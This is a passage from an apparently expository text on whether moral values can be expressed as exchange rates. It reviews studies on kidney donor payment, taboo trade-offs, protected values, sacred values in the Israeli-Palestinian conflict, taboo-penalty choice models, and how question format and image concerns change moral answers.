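The war dilemma weighs lives against lives, whereas Elias, Lacetera and Macis studied whether people will accept a transaction they find morally troubling if it does enough good. After an earlier choice experiment, *Efficiency-Morality Trade-Offs in Repugnant Transactions* (2016), they surveyed 2,666 Americans about paying kidney donors, which is illegal in the United States. *Paying for Kidneys?* (2019) assigned each person one possible system, in which a public agency or the patient would pay donors $30,000 or $100,000, in cash or in another form such as tax credits.

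Respondents compared their system with the current ban five times. The first time, they were to assume that payment would leave the number of transplants at about 19,000 a year, roughly half of what patients needed. The number then rose in steps to 38,000, enough for everyone. Elias and colleagues assume that a person supports payment if

Π + ρ·Q ≥ 0

Here Π is how she feels about the system itself, *Q* is the number of extra transplants and ρ is how much each one matters to her. Suppose her dislike of payment counts for −6 points and every thousand extra transplants a year count for 1 point. She will oppose payment until it brings 6,000 more transplants a year, and that threshold gives an exchange rate between her moral objection and other people's health.

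About 18% of respondents switched from opposing to supporting payment as the number of transplants rose. Ercolano (2019) quotes Macis describing them as people who dislike paying donors but will accept it "if you tell me it can save a lot of lives". About 46% supported payment even if it brought no extra transplants, and 21% opposed it even if it ended the shortage. Another 4.5% switched from support to opposition, and 11% followed no clear pattern. So among people who began opposed and followed a clear pattern, slightly under half came to support payment.

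The survey gives no exchange rate for the 21% who never accepted payment. They might accept it for a larger benefit than the survey offered, or they might hold a protected value, which they wouldn't give up for any benefit. These two possibilities are hard to tell apart in practice, because payment can't do more for patients than end the shortage. *Safe by Design Regulation for Academic Experimentation and Value Conflicts* discusses an alternative to a single rate, in which a moral obligation sets a minimum. People may trade a value against others above that minimum but not below it.

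The survey was better at showing what people objected to. The size of the payment and whether it was in cash made no significant difference to support, but who paid did. Support was 64% if a public agency paid and there were no extra transplants, but only 63% if patients paid and everyone who needed a kidney got one. Half the respondents also gave moral ratings, which suggest that they thought it unfair to make patients pay. An analyst who asked only about payment by patients could have mistaken this concern about fairness for an objection to paying donors at all.

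Respondents had no power to legalise payment, so Elias and colleagues added a choice with real money. They offered most respondents an extra dollar for letting the researchers give a dollar to a foundation that favours compensating donors. Only 21.4% of those who had always opposed payment agreed, compared with 42.9% of the others. This shows that many opponents would give up money for their view, although a dollar is a very small amount.

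When the team ran a separate survey in which each person saw only one number of transplants, support rose with that number at a similar rate. This is reassuring because seeing the number rise could have encouraged people to switch, and the sofa ratings came out differently when people saw all the versions together.

The exchange rate was less stable when respondents had to think about ethics first. Half of them rated the systems on principles such as fairness and human dignity before answering. In that group, 15.4% switched to supporting payment, compared with 19.6% of the others. Elias and colleagues call the two groups broadly similar, and overall they were. But meeting another ten percentage points of the need for kidneys raised support by 2.1 points among those who rated the systems first and 3.1 points among the others. By that measure, it took about 50% more transplants to win over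 the same number of people after the moral questions.

### Steady prices and shifting choices

Another argument for trades is that prices can be less sensitive than choices to irrelevant details of a question. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences* (Lee, Mazar and Morewedge, 2026) reports 22 studies of this. Some participants chose between options, while others stated the most they would pay for each, or the least they would accept to give it up. The researchers counted the option with the higher price as the preferred one. They then changed something that shouldn't matter, such as by adding a decoy, an unattractive third option that makes one of the others look better.

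| Option | What changed | Preferred it by choice | Preferred it by price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger apartment, longer commute | Decoy added | 51% → 79% | 82% → 80% |
| Five-star restaurant, longer drive | Decoy added | 30% → 52% | 91% → 92% |
| Lottery with the bigger prize | Giving up a ticket instead of getting one | 93% → 58% | 93% → 90% |
| Apartment nearer the supermarket, longer commute | Decoy added | 48% → 64% | 47% → 61% |

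The lotteries paid real money, while the other questions were hypothetical. In the first three rows, the decoy shifted choices a lot but hardly changed prices. Lee and colleagues think that naming a price makes people compare the options with what similar things cost elsewhere, which weakens the decoy's influence. The decoy's influence weakens this way only if the options differ in something that affects market prices, such as size or star rating. Distance to the supermarket has little effect on rent, and in the last row the decoy shifted prices about as much as choices.

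The restaurant example shows that a steady answer can be inaccurate. Without the decoy, 70% of people chose a four-star restaurant five minutes away over a five-star one 25 minutes away, but 91% put a higher price on the five-star dinner. Booking tables based on those prices would send most of them to the restaurant they didn't choose. The prices may have been steady because people based them on what a five-star dinner usually costs, which has little to do with the drive.

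*Incentivized and non-incentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice* (Hascher, Desai and Krajbich, 2021) reports two experiments in which ratings of how much people liked things predicted their choices better than the prices they were willing to pay. An exchange rate in dollars requires the right amounts as well as the right order, and the amounts people give depend on how researchers ask for them. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (Gao and Jung) reports five studies with 2,941 people in which price lists produced lower values than asking people to name a figure, though in theory the two should agree.

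Lives have no market price, so Lee and colleagues predicted that pricing would not make people's answers about them more consistent. They tested this on 203 people with a well-known problem about an outbreak of disease, in which a government can choose a safe programme or a risky one. When the question described the results as deaths, 63% preferred the risky programme, compared with 29% when it described the same results as lives saved. This effect did not differ significantly when people were asked what share of its budget the government should pay for each programme, instead of which one they preferred. With only about 50 people in each group, the study could have missed even a large difference, but it does not support the idea that putting a price on lives makes moral answers more consistent.

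## The case that some values should not be put as trades

About a fifth of the Americans in the kidney survey never accepted payment, perhaps because the survey didn't reach their exchange rate. Psychologists who study taboo trade-offs suggest instead that some people think it wrong to put any price on certain things. If the psychologists are right, any exchange rate fitted to such a refusal, however high, misdescribes the person who refused.

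### Why some comparisons offend

Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, give two reasons why people balk at a comparison. It may be difficult, because few people have practice at weighing, say, a wetland against a motorway. Or making the comparison may itself be wrong, which Fiske and Tetlock put as "to compare is to destroy". A father who works out what sum he would take for his daughter has already failed as a father, even if the sum is enormous and nobody is offering it.

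One theory predicts which comparisons will offend by dividing social life into four kinds of relationship. Members of a family share what they have, soldiers defer to rank, voters get one vote each, and shoppers pay the price. People usually compare things easily within one kind of relationship. They take offence when somebody applies the rules of one kind to another, and most of all when somebody brings prices into a relationship based on sharing. The reverse bothers them less. For example, a baker who gives bread to a hungry customer seems nice. Cultures differ in which rules apply where, so an analyst can't tell from the theory alone which trades a particular group will find taboo.

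Hospitals and governments have to make some of these trades anyway. Fiske and Tetlock say that officials protect themselves by obscuring the trade, delaying it or passing it to someone else, and that being open about it is probably the worst political tactic. This is a problem for the argument that surveys only make explicit what institutions already do, because the public may tolerate the practice only as long as nobody describes it openly.

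### Anger at people who hesitate

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) tested these ideas on 127 students from campus political groups. The students judged five routine purchases, such as a house or a doctor's services, and nine that the researchers expected to be taboo, such as votes, body parts and the right to adopt an orphan. The researchers measured outrage on a scale from 1 to 7, combining anger, harsh judgments of anyone who would allow the trade, and willingness to punish. Outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo trades and 2.68 for the routine ones. Libertarians were barely annoyed by either kind, while socialists disliked even some of the routine purchases. With only 12 libertarians and 14 socialists, these differences are rough, but they suggest that taboos depend on politics.

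A second experiment used the liver-transplant dilemma from Yudkowsky's essay. Tetlock and colleagues told 228 people about Robert, a hospital director who could save a five-year-old boy called Johnny for $1 million or use the money for equipment and salaries. Some read that Robert had found the decision easy and made it quickly. Others read that he had found it very difficult and had thought about it for a long time. Their average outrage was:

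| | Easy, quick decision | Difficult, slow decision |
|---|---|---|
| Robert saved Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Robert kept the money for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |

Readers were much angrier with Robert when he agonised before saving Johnny than when he saved him at once. But when Robert had one liver and had to choose between Johnny and another sick child, readers were less outraged if he took his time (3.18) than if he decided quickly (4.37). Tetlock calls this kind of choice a tragic trade-off because there is something sacred on both sides.

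Readers could be angry at the director and still have an exchange rate of their own. A reader who thinks a child's life is worth at least $20 million could be furious with a director who agonises over $1 million, because his hesitation suggests to her that he values a child at about that much. The experiment shows that people condemn anyone who comes close to taking the money, which gives survey respondents a good reason not to come close either.

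Thinking about a taboo trade may also affect what people do next. People who had read about Johnny and the million dollars were more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign than those who had read about the two boys (4.88 compared with 4.06 out of 7). Tetlock and colleagues call this "moral cleansing", an attempt to feel moral again after considering the trade. They accept that the story could instead have convinced readers that hospitals needed more help. Either way, a taboo question early in a survey could change the answers to later ones.

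### Protected values

Baron and Spranca proposed in *Protected Values* (1997) that the values people refuse to trade for any benefit come from rules about what a person may do. On this view, people care about taking part in a transaction as well as about its results.

*How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) describes people for whom forests are a protected value. These people say they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if their purchase would change nothing. They often say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one, and they are less willing than other people to destroy one forest to save several. An exchange rate can't represent these judgments, because it puts a value on forests, and these people are following a rule against helping to destroy them.

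### Money in a peace deal

The best-known evidence that money can harden such a refusal comes from the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. All of them opposed compromise on the issues they were asked about. The researchers called respondents moral absolutists if they also said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify compromise. Among the settlers, 46% were absolutists about giving up land. Among the students, 54% were absolutists about Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return. Most of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return.

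Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. In one of the students' experiments, the versions were:

- **Basic deal:** there would be two states, and Palestinians would give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem.
- **Deal with money:** the same, and Israel would pay each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years.
- **Deal with a symbolic concession:** the basic deal, and Israel would formally give up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank.

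In the settlers' version with money, the United States would pay Israel $1 billion a year for a century. In some other experiments, the added benefit was a life free of war and terrorism instead of cash.

The added benefit reduced both anger and support for violent opposition to the deal among settlers and students who weren't absolutists, as an economist would expect, but it increased both among absolutists. The symbolic concessions had no cash value, yet they cut the odds of intense anger and disgust among absolutist students by about half, and the odds of strong support for violence among absolutist settlers by three quarters. Participants didn't think these concessions made a deal more likely to succeed, so that can't explain the reductions.

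Because the versions were assigned at random, the effect of the added benefit is credible within each group. Whether holding the issue sacred caused the opposite reactions is less clear, because absolutists may have differed from the others in other ways too. For example, if they trusted the other side less, they may have taken an offer of money as a sign of a trick, much as some Swiss residents may have taken compensation as a sign that the repository was dangerous. Each experiment also tried only one sum, so the results don't show whether ten times as much would have changed anyone's mind. *What Sustains Wars*, a later article from the same line of research, warns that trying to buy off would-be extremists "could well backfire". That is plausible, but people's reactions to an imaginary treaty are weak evidence of how militants would respond to real money.

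Israelis and Palestinians will trade off some of the same issues when nobody mentions money. In spring 2022, before the war in Gaza, Cavatorta, Groom and Sher asked 679 Israelis and 1,197 Palestinians to rank eight possible peace agreements and the status quo (*Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, 2025). The agreements combined eight components, including settlements, holy sites and the status of Jerusalem. The team fitted scores to the rankings with a model related to Bradley-Terry. Of the 256 possible agreements, 55 scored higher than the status quo on both sides.

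This fits the finding that absolutists soften when the other side gives up something sacred too. But Cavatorta and colleagues assumed that respondents would trade any component for any other, and their scores are averages. If one Israeli in five would reject any agreement that shared Jerusalem, averaging their answers with everyone else's could easily obscure that.

### How firm protected values are

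Baron and Leshner suspected that people declare a value absolute before they have thought of the hard cases. Someone who says that no benefit could justify cutting down a rainforest may not have considered benefits such as a cure for malaria.

In one of their seven experiments, 63 people said whether each of eight actions, such as making a species of fish extinct, was "not acceptable no matter how great the benefits". The researchers then asked some of them to try to think of a benefit that would be great enough. Among people who did this for half of the actions, the share of those actions they called unacceptable however great the benefits fell from 48% to 34%. The share stayed at about 46% for the other actions. In a similar experiment that offered more qualified answers, such as saying that an action was unacceptable as a rule but had exceptions, the share only fell from 57% to 54%, which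 could be chance.

In a stronger test, which used small risks, 49 people decided whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might, for instance, feed poor countries but wipe out a wild plant. The table shows how often they approved it when the benefit was certain. A case counts as protected if the person had said the wheat would be acceptable only if it did no harm, or unacceptable even then.

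| Chance of harm | Protected | Not protected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 43% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28% | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 51% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 34% |

If no benefit could make up for losing a species, then no benefit should make up for a small chance of losing one, because a government that kept taking that chance would eventually lose some. Yet people approved the wheat in 43% of the protected cases when the chance was one in ten million, though Baron and Leshner admit that these people may have treated that chance as zero. In a further experiment, Baron and Leshner varied the number of harms as well as the risk, and found that people with protected values were about as sensitive to the number as everyone else. They conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held".

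That conclusion is too strong for some of the values. In the experiment with 63 people, participants reconsidered 51 protected answers and kept 34 of them. In 16 of those 34 cases, they repeated that no benefit could justify the action just after writing down one that would. They may have been inconsistent, or they may have thought the benefit too unrealistic to count. The instructions also hinted that people could often imagine such benefits, so some participants who changed their answers may have done so only to comply. The table also shows that people with protected values were much less willing to approve the wheat at every level of risk.

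The exceptions people gave to their protected values were seldom prices. Of the 33 exceptions, 20 were like-for-like exchanges, such as one species for several others, and only nine involved a different kind of good. The researchers had asked about like-for-like exchanges earlier in the questionnaire, which may have suggested them. Still, most of the exceptions are tragic trade-offs, which a person can accept without having a rate in dollars. She might break a promise to a friend to save a drowning stranger, but that doesn't mean she would break it for money.

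A model with a single scale implies that she would. *Taboo trade-off aversion* (Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues, 2018) explains the problem with a thought experiment from Harel and Porat. In a slightly adapted version, a government will spend up to €2 million to save a life, and no more. It would also torture a suspected terrorist to save a life. On a single scale, torture is then less bad than a death, and a death is less bad than losing €3 million, so the government should torture a suspect to prevent €3 million of damage to property. Most people would be appalled. A defender of trades can fairly say that refusing makes the three choices circular. But the government accepted torture only to save a life, and no life is at stake in the last choice.

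How much people with protected values seem to weigh consequences also depends on how the question is asked. In *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, Bartels and Medin gave 74 students a set of problems. In one, a dam threatened 20 species of fish, and opening it would save them but wipe out some species downstream. Half the students named the largest loss downstream that they would accept. The others said yes or no to a series of losses, from 2 species to 18. Students with more protected values accepted smaller losses when they named the limit themselves (a correlation of −0.57), but larger losses when they answered yes or no (0.38).

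Bartels and Medin compare this to selling an heirloom. The owner may be reluctant to sell at any price, but once she decides to sell, respect for the heirloom requires her to get the best price she can. A long series of trades may suggest to people that the decision to sell has already been made. An analyst who used only this format could conclude that the people most attached to the fish were the most willing to bargain.

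### A penalty for taking the money

Chorus and colleagues built a model for people who dislike taboo trades but don't always refuse them. Like most models of choice, it adds up the value of everything that an option changes. It then subtracts a fixed amount if the option accepts a loss of something sacred in return for a gain in something ordinary:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + τ·I

Each *x* is a change from the present situation, such as five more deaths on the roads, and its β is the weight a person gives to that change. *I* is 1 if the option involves a taboo trade and 0 if it doesn't, and the penalty τ is negative. The chance of choosing the option depends on its score as in the Bradley-Terry model. The penalty applies in only one direction, because people may think it shameful to take money for a life but not to spend money saving one.

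Suppose that for one woman a life is worth 1 point, a million dollars is worth 0.5 and the penalty for taking money for lives is 2. She will accept the loss of one life only if the money is worth at least 3 points, so she demands $6 million. For two lives the money must be worth 4 points, so she demands $8 million. A learner without the penalty in its model divides the money by the lives:

| Lives lost | Least she will accept | Rate the learner infers |
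|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6 million | $6 million per life |
| 2 | $8 million | $4 million per life |
| 10 | $24 million | $2.4 million per life |
| 100 | $204 million | $2.04 million per life |

Her values are the same in every row. A learner that had seen only the first row would predict that she would turn down $10 million for two lives, but she would accept it. A learner that had seen only the second would predict that she would take $5 million for one life, but she would refuse it. Paying to save a life carries no penalty, so she would pay at most $2 million per life, which neither learner would predict. If the first learner bought safety equipment on her behalf, it could spend three times as much per life as she wanted.

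This is also a problem for Baron and Leshner's suggestion that researchers measure trades with small amounts and extrapolate to larger ones. Extrapolating from the first row gives $600 million for 100 lives, almost three times what she would ask.

The penalty can explain why adding money to a deal sometimes makes it less acceptable. Suppose she is considering a painful concession for peace, and a payment turns it into a sale. The deal gains 0.5 points per million dollars but loses 2 points to the penalty, so any payment under $4 million makes it less acceptable to her. Chorus and colleagues mention a study by Kirsten Howard that found this pattern in organ donation. An offer of money made people less inclined to donate, and a much larger offer made them more inclined. The moral absolutists in Ginges and colleagues' study would say that no sum is large enough. The penalty would have to be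 infinite to represent them, and the model would then no longer describe a trade.

### Estimates from the Netherlands

Chorus and colleagues tested the model on 99 Dutch people who regularly drove to work. Each person voted for or against 16 imaginary transport schemes. Every scheme would raise or lower car tax by €300 a year, commuting time by 20 minutes a day, and the country's serious injuries by 100 and road deaths by five a year. Nine of the schemes saved drivers money or time but increased deaths or injuries.

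The estimated penalty was −0.44, nearly as large as the effect of a commute 20 minutes longer (−0.57). The estimate is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.23, and just misses the usual threshold for significance unless the test assumes in advance that the penalty can't be positive. Without the penalty, the estimates imply that five more deaths a year are as bad as about €242 more in annual tax for every car owner. Including the penalty lowers that figure to about €197.

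A version of the model that let the penalty vary between people fitted the answers much better. The average penalty was −0.65, with a standard deviation of 1.53. Assuming the penalties follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people are averse to taboo trades and the remaining third are, surprisingly, drawn to them. The model doesn't identify which respondents belong to each group.

The penalty means that certain combinations of changes get less support than the separate changes would predict, which may not reflect moral discomfort. The team didn't test other combinations or ask respondents which of the four features they held sacred. Respondents found the schemes with taboo trades no harder to judge than other schemes with as many conflicting effects, which is surprising if those trades distressed them. Some may have refused the trades only to look principled.

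Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025) applied the model to Dutch health policy with larger samples in *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*. In their first experiment, 708 people chose between insurance policies that differed in monthly premium and in how many patients would die because the insurance didn't cover their treatment. The penalty was −0.95 when the policy with more deaths cut premiums below their present level, and −0.43 when it raised them by less than the other policy did.

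Including the penalties greatly changed the exchange rate between money and lives. Without them, respondents appeared willing to pay €1.98 a month to save 1,000 lives. With them, the figure was €0.57, plus €20.26 a month to avoid the worse kind of taboo trade altogether. So the average respondent would want a monthly premium about €21 lower before accepting 1,000 more deaths, but only about €26 lower before accepting 10,000. Real people's answers therefore show the same pattern as the table of lives and millions.

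In the second experiment, 691 people chose between policies for funding the repair of damaged donor organs for transplant. The policies differed in deaths on the waiting list, patients' quality of life and premiums. On average, the choices showed no sign of a penalty. Smeele and colleagues also grouped respondents in both experiments who gave similar answers, which gives the best indication of how common the aversion is.

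| Experiment | People | Average penalty | Who showed the aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport schemes | 99 | −0.44 | About two thirds, if the penalty follows a bell curve |
| Health insurance | 708 | −0.95 and −0.43 | All three groups for the larger penalty, and two groups (83% of people) for the smaller |
| Donor organs | 691 | None (0.02, standard error 0.05) | One group of four (16% of people), on weak evidence |

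The insurance figures probably overstate the aversion. Smeele and colleagues set a penalty to zero whenever a group's answers showed a significant preference for taboo trades, on the grounds that nobody should be attracted to them, so their method could detect only aversion. Someone who always picked the policy with fewer deaths, regardless of how many fewer, would also appear to have a large penalty, whether she found the trade immoral or was just saving effort.

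The organ result is harder to dismiss. Selling organs is a standard example of a taboo trade, but this experiment asked about premiums and repairs, and most people apparently treated these as ordinary health spending. An analyst who assumed a penalty because the subject was organs would have been wrong about at least five in six respondents.

Even when the penalty is measured well, it is unclear whether it belongs among a person's values. Chorus and colleagues point out that citizens may feel no discomfort about a policy the government imposes without consulting anyone, because they haven't made the trade themselves. A transport ministry might reasonably leave the penalty out when deciding how much to spend on safer roads, although it would need the penalty to predict how people would vote in a referendum. Someone with a protected value could object that the ministry had kept the part of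 her answer that looked like a price and ignored her reason for not wanting to give one.

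## How far the form of the question changes moral answers

Researchers estimated the Dutch penalty for taboo trades from votes on schemes or choices between policies, and another kind of question might have produced a different number. They can test this by asking about the same options in two forms. If people have settled values, two equivalent questions should put the options in the same order, a principle called procedure invariance. Moral answers often violate it, though they don't always shift in the same direction.

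### Ratings and prices

Irwin and Baron (2001), in *Response mode effects and moral values*, ran five studies of products with features that buyers might object to on moral grounds. Participants answered some questions with a price and others with a different judgment, such as how likely they were to buy the product. The non-price answers reflected people's stated moral attitudes better than prices did, and prices for a product as a whole were especially unlikely to reflect them.

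Suppose a shopper is choosing between two tables. One is large, is made of wood from a cleared rainforest and usually sells for €400. The other is smaller, is made of plantation wood and usually sells for €300. She says she is more likely to buy the plantation table. But when a researcher asks for the most she would pay for each, she writes €350 for the rainforest table and €280 for the plantation one. An analyst who saw only her prices would conclude that she cared more about the extra size than about the forest.

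The proposed cause is compatibility, meaning that people give more weight to a feature if it comes in the same units as their answer. Someone pricing a piece of furniture thinks of features with a familiar money value, such as size and material. A forest has no familiar money value, so they may hardly consider it.

People asked for a price might also think they are being asked to guess what the table would sell for. Irwin and Baron found the same pattern in an experiment that controlled for people's goals in the task, so this misunderstanding probably isn't the whole explanation. In the 22 studies of decoys, people may have given steady answers because they relied on familiar shop prices. Relying on those prices would also give someone pricing the table little reason to think about forests.

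Ratings that match stated attitudes are not necessarily more accurate. A shopper gives up nothing by saying that she disapproves of logging and is unlikely to buy the table, and she might still buy it when she sees it in the shop.

### Filling in a number

The form of a question can also change judgments about lives when money isn't mentioned. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies in which 719 people judged two ways of sacrificing one person. One was to kill the person directly and save many others. The other was to cause the death through an intervening mechanism and save only a few. People who rated the two acts separately thought the direct killing was worse, but when people saw both together, they thought the indirect one was worse.

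Work by Bartels (2008) suggests why. He found that people rely more on moral rules when the situation draws attention to a broken rule than when it draws attention to costs and benefits. People who judge a direct killing on its own notice mainly that it is a killing, but when they compare it with another act that also kills someone, they notice how many people it saves. Pairwise comparisons may therefore lead people to give numbers more weight than they would if they judged each option alone.

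Landy and colleagues also used matching questions, in which people fill in a missing number to make two options equally good. For example, a question might ask how many people a direct killing would have to save to be morally equal to an indirect killing that saves five. If someone writes 10, her answer implies that a direct killing that saves 20 is better than the indirect one. She might still call it worse if asked to choose between them.

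In the last of the six studies, 134 students answered both kinds of question in two sessions about two weeks apart. Landy (2023) reported that they favoured the direct killing 86% of the time when matching, compared with 54% when choosing and 52% when rating. Students who said they trusted their intuition were somewhat more likely to reverse their answers in this way (a correlation of 0.24). Some students may have changed their minds between the sessions, but the team had already found the same difference between separate groups of people.

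The form of the question also changes moral answers when no killing is involved. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, asked 500 people about pairs of treatments in which one was more effective and the other gave patients a better quality of life. People put effectiveness first more often when matching than when choosing or rating. They also did so more often when they saw the treatments together than when they saw them one after the other.

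These reversals show that at least some answers don't come from a fixed ranking, but they can't show which answer is closer to what people value. Someone who sees both killings together learns how many more people she could save, which is relevant to her choice. But a matching question has no natural answer for someone who thinks no number would be enough.

### A direct question or a price list

*Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns* (Bénabou, Falk and colleagues, 2024) compared a single direct question with a price list, using real money. The researchers offered 697 people in Bonn a choice between money for themselves and a €350 donation to a charity in India. The donation would treat five people with tuberculosis, which the researchers calculated would save one life on average.

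Some participants made a single choice between the donation and €100. The others filled in a price list of 21 amounts, from €0 to €200. In each session of about 19 participants, the researchers carried out the decisions of one randomly drawn pair. If that pair had filled in price lists, each amount was equally likely to be the one used.

The team also varied how much people would worry about their image. In the weak condition, a participant who hadn't made any decisions handed out the payments in sealed envelopes, so even the researchers couldn't tell who had chosen what. In the strong condition, participants knew in advance that they would have to read their decisions aloud to a committee of three students, who would rate how socially minded they were. The table shows how many people chose the donation over €100.

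| Image concern | Direct question | Price list | Evidence for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 58.8% | 48.3% | p = 0.065 |
| Strong | 62.5% | 71.9% | p = 0.070 |

Both gaps narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance, and Bénabou and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, so we can't be sure which format produces more donations in either condition. We can be fairly confident, though, that an audience matters more with a price list. The committee raised donations by 23.6 percentage points on the list but only 3.7 points with the direct question, and the difference between these increases is significant at the 1% level.

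### Why an audience matters more on a price list

The explanation builds on Bénabou and Tirole's earlier model of image concern. Each person chooses whether to donate so as to maximise

utility = (v·e − c)·a + μ·v̂

Here *a* is 1 if she donates and 0 if she takes the money, *e* is the good the donation does, *v* is how much she cares about that good, and *c* is the money she gives up. As in the earlier model, observers, who can include her future self, estimate *v* from her decision. Their estimate is *v̂*, and *μ* is how much that estimate matters to her. If *μ* is zero, both formats reveal her true price, *v·e*.

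Suppose half the participants are like Alice, who would give up to €175 to save the life if nobody would draw conclusions about them from the choice. The other half are like Bob, who would give only up to €95 in the same situation. Both care a little about their image, and looking like Alice instead of Bob is worth €12 to each of them.

When the researchers ask directly about €100, Bob donates, even though the money is worth €5 more to him than the donation. He does so because if everyone donates, he looks average, which is worth €6 more to him than being seen as he really is.

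On a price list, observers can see exactly where a person switches to taking the money. To pass for Alice, Bob has to turn down everything up to €175. The chance of drawing an amount between €95 and €175 is 40%, and these amounts are on average €40 more than the donation is worth to him. His expected loss is therefore €16, which is more than the €12 the image is worth to him, so he answers honestly and takes the money at €100. Bénabou and colleagues call this the discouragement effect.

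Two other effects make it cheaper to look good on a list. The first is the cheap-talk effect. Someone who promises to turn down anything up to €150 gives up nothing if the draw is €180, because she then takes the money. The second is the cheap-act effect. If she does have to keep her promise, the amount she turns down is usually well below €150, and €75 on average. For a promise to turn down anything up to €200, that average is €100. As people care more about their image, they make bigger promises. The cheap-talk effect then shrinks because they are more likely to have to keep their promises, while the cheap-act effect grows because the gap between the amount promised and the average amount turned down gets wider.

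Now suppose the committee is watching, and looking like Alice is worth €60. If everyone turns down the whole list, Bob looks average, which is worth €30 more to him than looking like Bob. He has a 52.5% chance of drawing more than €95, and in that case turning down the money loses him €52.50 on average. His expected loss is about €27.60, which is less than the €30 he gains, so he turns down everything, including €200. But if the researchers asked him directly about €160, he would take it, because donating would cost him €65 for certain and even looking like Alice is worth only €60.

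With these numbers, though, the list produces more donations only at prices above €125. At €100, the price in the experiment, Bob donates in both formats when the committee is watching. In an earlier version of the paper, Bénabou, Falk and colleagues (2023) analysed a more realistic model, with many kinds of people instead of two. In that model, the list still produces more donations when image concerns are strong, but either format can produce more when they are weak. The model therefore gives only limited support to the drop from 59% to 48%, for which the statistical evidence is also marginal.

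The two formats might also differ for reasons unrelated to image. To check, the team replaced the donation with a €35 voucher for the university's online shop, since choosing a voucher reveals little about anyone's morals. They recruited 366 new participants and divided all the amounts of money by ten. Of those who answered the direct question, 25.3% preferred the voucher to €10, compared with 29.8% of those who filled in a list, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.35).

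The margin of error for this difference runs from about 5 points lower on the list to 14 points higher. Lists are therefore unlikely to generally lower such answers by ten points, as they did for private donations, but they could still generally raise them by nine points, as they did in front of the committee. The voucher experiment also took place online, without a committee.

### People who seem to refuse any price

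Bob weighs costs against benefits throughout, but his answers on the list make him look like someone with a protected value. An analyst who fitted a taboo penalty to those answers would estimate a very large one, even though Bob would accept €96 in private.

In the experiment, 26.4% of people who filled in a price list turned down even €200 when image concern was weak, compared with 43.8% when a committee made it strong. The committee can't have given the additional one in six people a new moral principle, although it may have reminded some of them of principles they already held. Bénabou and colleagues treat the 26.4% as an upper limit on the share of participants who would refuse every price.

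The true share could be far smaller, because some of these people may have wanted to look good to themselves and others might have accepted €1,000. The donation was also worth more than any amount on the list. Someone who cared only about results, and who would have given any payment to the same charity, should have turned down every amount, because €350 treats more patients than €200.

A similar share of people refuse when the trade is hypothetical. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* describes a survey about aid programmes that either give out cash or save children's lives. About a quarter of respondents said no number of extra cash transfers would persuade them to give up saving one more child. IDinsight suggests that they may have had deep moral convictions or refused to engage with the question.

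Image concern is another possible explanation, and it could be especially strong in a survey. If the researchers never carry out any of the choices, Bob's expected loss from refusing everything is zero, so even a slight wish to look good is enough to make him refuse. In *Identity as Self-Image*, Bénabou and Henkel (2025) include among the effects of concern for self-image hypothetical bias, which is the gap between what people say they would do and what they do when the stakes are real.

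### Calling the same choice a sale

People's answers can also change when a question describes the same payoffs in the language of buying and selling. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2024), in *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation*, tested this with 453 people in Toulouse, most of them economics students. In each of two rounds, participants made 20 anonymous choices between leaving things as they were and gaining points, which were worth real money, at another participant's expense. In one choice, the person deciding had 200 points and the other participant had 190. The person deciding could gain 20 points, but the other would lose 130.

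The neutral wording called the options X and Y, while the market wording described the person deciding as a seller who could sell a faulty good to a buyer. The points were the same in both versions. Participants chose the selfish option 44% of the time with neutral wording and 58% with market wording. In the choice between 20 points for oneself and 130 for the other person, the figures were 38% and 58%.

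In another version, the instructions stressed that each participant was equally likely to get either role. This reminder reduced selfish choices by about 15 percentage points with neutral wording and 19 with market wording. It also weakened the effect of the market wording. When the same people answered with both wordings, the market version raised selfish choices by 7 points. When separate groups each saw one wording, the increase was 3 points and could be due to chance.

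The researchers used these answers to estimate two motives. One is a dislike of being better off than the other person, written *β*. The other, *κ*, is a Kantian moral concern, after the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. Someone with this concern asks what she would get if the roles were reversed and the other person made the same choice as she did. If *G* is her gain and *L* is the other person's loss, she takes the selfish option when

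- **without the reminder:** G ≥ β(G + L)
- **with the reminder:** G − κL ≥ β(G + L)

The model assumes that without the reminder, people don't think about swapping roles at all. The table shows the estimates for everyone who answered both with and without the reminder, and for two narrower groups.

| Group and motive | Neutral wording | Market wording | Evidence for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
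| Everyone: dislike of being ahead | 0.230 | 0.106 | p = 0.003 |
| Everyone: Kantian concern | 0.223 | 0.196 | p = 0.738 |
| Changed at least one answer: dislike of being ahead | 0.194 | 0.099 | p = 0.009 |
| Changed at least one answer: Kantian concern | 0.258 | 0.228 | p = 0.721 |
| Mostly changed in the predicted direction: dislike of being ahead | 0.147 | 0.089 | p = 0.159 |
| Mostly changed in the predicted direction: Kantian concern | 0.441 | 0.255 | p = 0.120 |

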